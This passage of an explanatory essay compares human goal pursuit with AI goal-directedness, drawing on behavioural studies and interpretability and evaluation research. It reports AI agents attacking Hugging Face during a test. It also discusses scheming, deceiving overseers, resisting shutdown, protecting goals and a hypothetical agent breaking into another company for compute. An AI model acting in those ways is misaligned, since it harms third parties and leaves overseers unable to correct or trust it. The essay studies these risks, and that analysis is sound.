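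These experiments show that people invent reasons without realising it, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong about their goals. The shoppers didn't know why they preferred the pair on the right, but they presumably did want good stockings. The moral survey is stronger evidence of this, since a person who will defend either answer may not have had a settled view to report. Someone who says "I want to save as much as possible" could also have had no settled view, and have come up with the goal because somebody asked.

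Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson make a stronger claim in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people hide selfish motives even from themselves, because it is easier to convince others of a flattering motive if one believes in it. Jon's talk of saving would then serve to make him look responsible, and it would do that whether or not he saved. (Ngo's idea that people choose goals to fit their conceptions of themselves is similar, but needs no audience.)

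In *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (2017), Christine Exley and Jeffrey Naecker let people agree to lose money if they failed to follow through on an action, and varied whether others would learn of that choice. Significantly more people agreed when others would learn of it. So the demand for commitment, which looks like evidence of weak will, partly reflects a wish to impress others.

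Gym contracts fit this explanation less well. DellaVigna and Malmendier considered whether members pay the monthly fee to feel virtuous or to impress their friends. But the ten-visit pass also comes with a card that members can show their friends, and the annual contract ought to impress people more than the monthly one. If members wanted to look committed, they should have renewed the annual contract more often than the monthly one, but they renewed it less often.

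### Wanting other things as well

Someone can report a goal correctly, have plenty of self-control, and still fall short of it because it competes with other goals. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, studied this using happiness, which many people would name as their aim in life. They gave 2,699 people pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and one that pays $140,000 and leaves time for only six. People said which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

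The option people said they would choose was the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time, compared with the 50% that random answers would produce. In all seven scenarios that involved money, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, for example, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% said the reverse. When students compared an apple with an orange, only 5% of their answers disagreed, but when they compared following their interests with a more practical career, 35% expected more happiness from their interests but would choose the career, and 3% said the reverse.

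Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to predict the students' choices, even after accounting for expected happiness. Expected happiness was a far stronger predictor than any of these. Across all the scenarios, it explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven factors raised this only to 41%. In the career scenario, however, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

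People who choose the option they expect to make them happier may still care about other things, because the alternative may not have been tempting enough. Some of the Denver patients chose between an easier, better-paid life and one that would leave a legacy, at three different salaries. Of those who answered consistently as the salary rose, 22% went against their expected happiness at least once, compared with an average of 12% at any single salary.

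Only 7% of the students said that any such choices of theirs had been mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from the one they thought they would choose. The main results held when the researchers excluded these cases, which look like weakness of will. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes the work as raising doubts about whether happiness is what drives people's choices. Some psychologists still regard the same pattern as an error, in which people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary. Because every choice was imaginary, the study compares two kinds of statement and does not test either against conduct.

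### Three versions of Jon

We can now say what would distinguish the explanations in Jon's case. Suppose he knows about the transfer and understands it.

| What happens | Jon is weak-willed and knows it | Jon mainly wants to look thrifty | Jon wants savings but also peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank privately offers to lock him into a savings plan | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| The bank makes the same offer in front of his colleagues | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
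| The bank doubles the interest | May still put off the form | Does nothing | May fill in the form |
| He sees that he has saved only 1,000 | Regrets it | Explains it away | Accepts it |

No single row is conclusive. An overconfident Jon would decline the lock and put off the form for another year, and his regret can be as insincere as his original statement. Several explanations may also be true at once. But we would learn much more from answers to all four questions than from his account balance.

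### Whether inefficiency shows indifference

People often skip these tests. They argue that if someone says they want something but pursues it in an expensive or ineffective way, when a cheap and effective way is available, they can't want it very much. Simler and Hanson reason like this about schools, medicine and charity. One could similarly argue that employers who ask for expensive degrees, when an intelligence test would be cheaper, aren't really looking for intelligence.

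We can write the inference down. Suppose a person values the goal at $v$, believes that a method would achieve it with probability $p$, and faces a total cost of $c$. If she maximises and doesn't use the method, then

$$pv \le c, \quad\text{so}\quad v \le \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose Jon would pay at most 100 to avoid filling in the form. If he is sure that the transfer will work, he values the extra 2,000 in savings at no more than 100, which is close to indifference. But if he thinks there is only a 5% chance that he would leave the transfer running, the limit rises to 2,000 and we can infer nothing about how much he values the savings. It is also easy to underestimate the burden of acting. An employer who introduces a test may face awkward questions and legal risks, and would be doing something that other firms don't.

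Salamon's argument undermines the inference more deeply, because it implies that people don't compare the methods at all. If Jon never considered the transfer, his failure to use it puts no limit on $v$. Assuming that people maximise with accurate beliefs also causes trouble with the gym members. What they paid implies that they valued a visit at more than $17, but how often they went implies that they often thought a visit wasn't worth the effort, even once it was free. These inferences are hard to combine into one sensible objective, but they make sense together if the members misjudged what they would do later.

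One person's failure to use a method this year proves little. But defenders of the inference can reasonably reply that if hardly anyone uses a method that has been well known, cheap and effective for decades, ignorance is a poor explanation. They can also argue for a weaker conclusion, that people care more about other things than they admit. This is often true, and may be true of Jon, but showing it in his case still requires evidence that he considered the alternative and rejected it.

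Outsiders can also mistake the goal. Behavioral Scientist's *Rationalizing the “Irrational”* discusses members of a Chicago gang who earned little more than the minimum wage and faced a 27% chance of dying over four years. Joining the gang looks absurd as a way to make money, but it makes more sense if a man needs a certain income or status to attract a partner and a safe, badly paid job would never get him there. The article describes no evidence that the gang members had this goal. One way to test the idea would be to see whether men left the gang once they had a partner.

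### Goals that people won't drop

People don't always neglect their goals. They also hold on to them for too long. Holton, Niv and O’Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review experiments in which people kept pursuing a goal after a better one had appeared. (Eleanor Holton, a neuroscientist, is not the Holton who wrote about weakness of will.)

In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the cost of each either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stay with their choice. They hadn't yet spent anything on it, so this can't be the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist because of what they have already invested. In another experiment, people made progress towards a goal while receiving information about its value and the value of the alternatives. They should sometimes have switched, but they increasingly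 ignored information about the alternatives, though they did respond when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the other goals, which suggests they had stopped looking at them.

These people failed to maximise the rewards the experimenters set. Holton and colleagues argue that the same tendency can be useful in ordinary life. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe in the shop, and can ask a housemate to buy the pasta. If the shop has run out of pasta sheets, she may drive to another one instead of cooking something else. That looks wasteful, but it saves her from planning the meal again.

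A fixed goal also protects people from temptation. Suppose that each time Mara reconsiders her transfer, she has a 5% chance of finding an account that pays 200 more and a 2% chance of giving in to temptation and cancelling, which would cost her 1,500. On average she gains $0.05 \times 200 = 10$ and loses $0.02 \times 1{,}500 = 30$, so she does better not to reconsider. Philosophers call this policy *rational non-reconsideration*. It is the opposite of weakness of will as Richard Holton defined it, and it makes sense only while the expected loss from giving in exceeds the expected gain from finding a better option.

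Goals can also motivate people. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which someone takes up a sport for company or exercise but, once the game begins, mostly wants to win. Trying to score is easier than working out from minute to minute what would be best for one's health. But winning can replace the original goal, and a player may carry on with an injury even though doing so defeats the original purpose.

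People cling to goals in the laboratory and neglect the ones they announce at New Year, perhaps because the participants in these experiments had a definite goal and an obvious next step. "Save as much as possible" has no next step until Jon picks a plan. If he picked one, the same stubbornness might help him, or it might keep him on a strict budget long after he should have switched to the transfer.

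## Whether AI systems are optimizers, and what the human case shows

Whether an AI system is an optimizer depends on the definition, as it does for Mara and Jon. But researchers can test some of the definitions much more directly on AI systems than on people, because they can inspect and alter a trained network's internal workings and run it many times on the same problem.

The outcome definitions are the easiest for AI systems to meet. A strong chess program reaches winning positions from almost any opening, whatever a weaker opponent does, so it optimizes for winning by Flint's definition and has many bits of optimization power by Yudkowsky's. We can't infer from this how it chooses its moves.

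### Look-ahead inside trained networks

We know that traditional chess programs search because programmers wrote the search into them. It is harder to tell whether a neural network has learned to search during training. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which still plays well when it picks each move after one pass through its 15 layers. The network might choose its moves by recognising patterns on the board or by working out what will happen next.

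The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version of it couldn't. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice, such as adding a piece, and recorded the numbers. They then ran the original puzzle again but replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered board. If the network's answer got worse, it had relied on information stored at that square.

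The network turned out to rely heavily on the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the numbers for this square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. If the network had given that move a probability of 50%, the new probability would be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%.$$

Most other squares mattered far less. A simple program could also use the network's internal numbers to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

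This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult puzzles, though Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position. Following one line of play isn't a search in the 2019 sense, which requires comparing candidates. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Considering several lines is closer to a search in that sense, but the definition also requires an explicit score for comparing them.

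*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent's training was model-free, so nobody had given it a planning procedure, but the researchers found plans in its internal activity. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed. It also played better with extra computing time. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the solution at the same time.

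But a network can compute the right answer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead worked in these 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" much as it did in the puzzles the network solved. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the later layers shifted the choice towards a safer move. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

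The network resembles Jon in the version where he compares all four plans, finds the transfer best and then does nothing. It differs from the people in the pruning experiments, who tended to stop thinking when they reached a large loss and so never found out what followed. The network had computed what followed the sacrifice and still played a different move. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move in every puzzle of this kind.

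### Planning a word ahead

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if something inside it represents a later word and causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it in the text before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information about a plan that researchers can detect in a model from information that the model uses.

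In the simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", it should first write "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest got such articles right consistently. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Middle-sized models often wrote "a" by mistake, but amplifying their "accountant" features made "an" more likely, so these models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

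The models planned much less when they wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom built the line to lead up to it. Earlier research had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did build lines this way.

These results concern small or older models and planning that the models don't write out. Many current systems write long chains of reasoning before they answer, in which they can list and compare options, as Mara does on paper. If the written comparison determines the answer, the system as a whole searches, even if the network can't plan a couplet in a single pass.

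### Whether models do as well as they can

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's score with the best score its own abilities allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score within its abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

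This measure is nearly the same as $S$, the measure for people who are paid to pursue an objective, but it counts only the options the agent can carry out. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities, and it builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is $1.5/2 = 0.75$, even if perfect measurement would have allowed a tower of 17.5 cm.

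In the experiment, models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error of around 10%. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead.

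The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Gemini models. None was clearly fully goal-directed in the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about the models.

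A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Companies may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times, much as Jon's wish for peace conflicts with saving. The formula also relies on a model making fuller use of its abilities in the small tasks than in the large one, so a model that made little effort in either would get a high score.

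### Wrong steps on the right map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal representations of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to cross a grid to a marked square, one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. It did worse when the route was harder. In grids without internal walls, every step was on a shortest path, but in the most maze-like grids only about two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

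In another version, the model had to fetch a key and unlock a door before it could reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The stated goal predicts most of the model's behaviour, but that association explains some of its mistakes. Barnett's imaginary network, which collects keys whether or not they are worth anything, is an extreme case of the same behaviour.

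The researchers trained separate programs to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. At best, the reconstructed maps had about 75% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the model's wrong steps would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs about the grid. Hedden would judge a person the same way, by asking whether her choice made sense given what she believed.

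The 58% needs some caution because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so an inaccurate map will justify some wrong steps by chance. Overall, the model's steps fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. Altering the model's activity in a single layer also didn't change its steps, at least at the positions from which the researchers had read the maps. There is good evidence that the model contains information about the grid, but much weaker evidence that it uses the reconstructed maps to choose its steps.

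The same is true of its plans. After the model had finished reasoning, another program could read the model's next step from its internal activity 66% of the time. For five steps in a row, the best result was 7%, which is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to read the plan reliably.

### The instruction and what the user needs

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on more recent models serve the objective a user states or the one the user needs. In one example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of these payments actually went through, so customers will pay twice if the agent does exactly what the owner asks.

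Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind in software and research. Each task has five requirements. The instruction covers at most two, and the agent can discover the rest by examining the project. They tested models from the GPT, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, MiMo, Gemma and Qwen families. For eight frontier models, the success rate was lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one, by between 53 percentage points (for GPT-5.6-Sol) and 67. A gap remained even when the agents could try up to four times, with feedback about what had gone wrong.

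Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence scored 16 to 34 points higher than agents told to follow it literally. Even so, the first group often fixed only the case the user had reported and missed the general rule, or never opened the record that would have settled the matter. These are failures to work out an objective, and the experiment doesn't measure how strongly the agents pursued the objective they had. But it shows why following instructions and doing what the user wants need separate tests.

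Investigators of real incidents can't vary the task in this way, so they have to infer an agent's aim from the records. In August 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR concluded that AI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Such records may fit several aims. An agent's written reasoning can help investigators tell which aim it had, just as it would help to know whether Alice the poker player was reasoning from her cards or from Bob's manner. But it helps only if it reflects what determined the agent's choice.

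### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Jon saves 1,000 every year, while another bad saver might save 3,000 one year and 500 the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a similar distinction to study how AI systems fail. They reason that a system pursuing the wrong goal should keep making the same errors, while the errors of a "hot mess" should vary from one attempt to the next.

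They ask a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 7 half the time and 9 the other half has an average of 8, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is 1 and its incoherence is $1/5 = 0.2$. A model that answers 6 or 14 equally often has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1.

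Incoherence describes the make-up of the error and is independent of its size:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The stronger model's error is a tenth of the weaker one's, but three quarters of each comes from scatter.

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier models at the time. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. In all of them, answers that took more reasoning or more actions were less consistent. Where there was a right answer to compare them with, incoherence also rose.

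Harder questions take more reasoning, so this could mean that models make more careless mistakes on harder questions. To check, the researchers divided each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning had much higher incoherence but about the same accuracy. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though a model may also reason for longer when it is already confused.

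Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, and averaging several answers reduced it more. Averaging three independent answers from the stronger model in the table would cut its variance to 0.01 and leave its squared bias at 0.01, so its incoherence would fall to 0.5. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

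Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly with model size, and that trend was noisy.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to copy an optimizer. The optimizer was a program that moves downhill on a bowl-shaped function,

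$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b),$$

whose lowest point is $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. The researchers then started each network at new points and let it follow its own predictions.

Larger networks got closer to the bottom of the bowl, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps. A critic replied that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of skill, not from having learned a different goal. That seems right. A network that always stops short of the bottom has a large bias, but it would be odd to say that stopping there is its goal.

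### What the measure leaves out

Critics also objected that the study doesn't measure incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an incoherence of 0, while a nearly perfect one whose few errors are random has an incoherence close to 1. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a measure based on a player's moves would rate perfect play as incoherent. One of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for the measure, and the paper now calls it "error-incoherence".

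A better argument for the measure is that a very capable system with the wrong goal would be able to achieve that goal and would keep doing so, which would make its failures consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of danger. The critics answer that a system hiding its aims would do its best on the researchers' questions, so its errors there would be unintentional and therefore scattered.

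Consistent errors are ambiguous too. If the target is the most Jon could have saved, his 1,000 a year is pure bias with no variance, but he doesn't want to be poor. He might be consistently pursuing peace, or failing to save in the same way every year. The measure can distinguish Jon from an erratic saver, but we can't use it to determine which explanation is true.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that almost none of the possible systems whose state changes over time optimize a fixed objective, so nobody should expect to get such an optimizer without considerable effort. A critic answered that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. A co-author accepted this and said that every such property takes hard work to produce. AI companies are doing a lot of that work because they want systems that can complete long tasks.

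The study's tasks had clear right answers, so it offers the least evidence about systems trained for the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues expect that when training rewards the wrong result, better-trained systems will produce that result more consistently. In light of their findings, they consider rewarding the wrong result a more important problem.

### Cleverer and less coherent

The study grew out of a survey by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. If this pattern continued, a superintelligent machine would behave incoherently rather than relentlessly pursue one goal.

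The survey measures opinions, and "coherent" can mean at least two things. One is that a simple goal describes what the system does, as with a thermostat. A large company is less coherent in this sense because it does thousands of things, even if its departments cooperate perfectly. The other is that the parts of a system don't work against each other. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same resolution is incoherent in this sense, however simple her goal. Cleverer entities can pursue more complicated goals, which would make them look less coherent in the first sense without making them less effective.

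Critics of the argument also answer that people, though inconsistent, build roads and helicopters. People can waste much of their effort and still have enough left to change the world. Engineers may procrastinate and planners may argue, but that doesn't protect an ant colony in the path of a new road. The colony is in danger because people are far more capable than ants and don't consider them when making plans.

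The answer counts against the claim that incoherent systems are harmless, but roads and helicopters are also built by organisations that check people's work. If an engineer forgets a calculation, a colleague may notice. The survey doesn't show whether a group of AI agents would correct one another's errors or add to them.

### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. A cleanly goal-directed system has one part that holds the goal and another that works out how to achieve it, somewhat like a navigation app, where you can change the destination without changing the route-finding software. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate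 the goals from the skills and beliefs.

People look messy by this standard. Mara's transfer came from a wish to save, a wish for her sister's approval and perhaps some dislike of making decisions every month. Nobody could replace "save" with "travel" in her mind and expect the rest to work as before. Yet "she wants to save" predicts much of what she does, so a messy system can pass a test based on predictions.

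The distinction matters for arguments about training. If a system is clean, a small change to the part that holds the goal could redirect all its abilities at once. One can then list the possible goals and consider which training would favour. If the system is messy, a new goal may require changes in many places, and that goal may govern only some of the system's behaviour. The grid experiment looks more like the messy case, since the useless key attracted the model on only some runs. But one small model in one kind of puzzle is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

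### Whether goals stay fixed

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related doubt about an assumption common in writing on AI risk. The assumption is that an advanced system will have a final goal that never changes, and that some outermost process will direct all the system's abilities towards it. But a system can be excellent at chess because it has a routine that searches for winning moves, whether or not it plays for the sake of some further, permanent goal. People are the most capable general reasoners we know of, and they don't seem to have such a goal. They revise what they care about, and they often welcome the change.

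One reply is that a system with a goal has a reason to protect it. If the system expects its goal to change, it can expect to do less for its present goal afterwards, so it might act now to prevent the change. People sometimes do this, as the smokers did when they put their own money at risk to constrain their future selves. But people also take up courses, friendships and religions in the hope that their priorities will change, so other reasons sometimes outweigh the reason to protect a goal. The coherence theorems don't support the reply either, because a utility function over whole histories can fit a person whose aims change every year.

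Another reply is that training may produce persistence even if nothing else does. A company that wants an AI agent to work on a project for a month will train it to stay on course, since an agent that stopped working on it after a week would fail. This is plausible, but it implies only a goal that lasts as long as the project. A builder can work on one house for a year without having a view on what anyone should build next.

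A third reply is that a temporary goal can be dangerous enough. An agent with a month to finish a project might be able to get more computers by breaking into another company. A goal that lasted only for the month, combined with too little concern for the company, would give it a reason to do so. So nostalgebraist's doubt is much stronger against arguments about what an AI would do with the distant future than against arguments about what it might do this week.

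### What each argument about risk requires

Writers on the dangers of AI often use the word "optimizer" without specifying which definition their argument depends on. Some arguments require only a weak form of optimization, while others require a stronger form than anyone has observed in people.

| Argument | What it requires | The human case |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system will push aside whatever it takes no account of | Large, reliable effects on the world | People do this to other species without sharing one goal |
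| A system that behaves well in training will pursue something else later | A goal that predicts its behaviour in new circumstances | Evolution selected for offspring, and people use contraception |
| A system will work out how to deceive its overseers | Some internal search, and an aim that outlasts the test | An hour of planning a day makes a prisoner dangerous |
| A system will seek resources and resist shutdown, almost whatever its goal | A lasting aim, and reasoning about means | People seek money and safety, but give up some of both for other things |
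| A small mistake in the goal will lead to disaster, because the system will push it to the extreme | Something close to maximising over its executable options | People seldom come close, except in short, well-practised tasks |

The first argument doesn't require search, but it does require effects beyond the computer, so Skalse's distinction between solving problems and steering the world matters to it. The second doesn't require search either, since a fixed habit of heading for green things would take a maze-running model to the wrong place. The third does require search, but the system can spend the rest of its time on harmless work.

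The fourth argument depends on how many other things the system cares about. Someone who wants to save as much money as possible may still refuse to steal. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles rely on this kind of partial goal-directedness, in which the end doesn't justify every means. Their score doesn't distinguish an AI system that falls short of full goal-directedness because it respects such limits, which would make it safer, from one that falls short because it carelessly stops measuring blocks too early.

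The human case is most reassuring about the last argument, because people rarely push one objective to its limit. They get tired, stop at a good enough option, and want other things. Their example can show that general intelligence is possible without a fixed goal, and great power without much consistency. But it can't show that AI systems will turn out the same way, because developers choose what to train for and keep measuring how far their systems fall short. Football coaches kept punting too often for more than a decade after Romer published his analysis, whereas a developer who found the same excess of caution in a model could retrain it.
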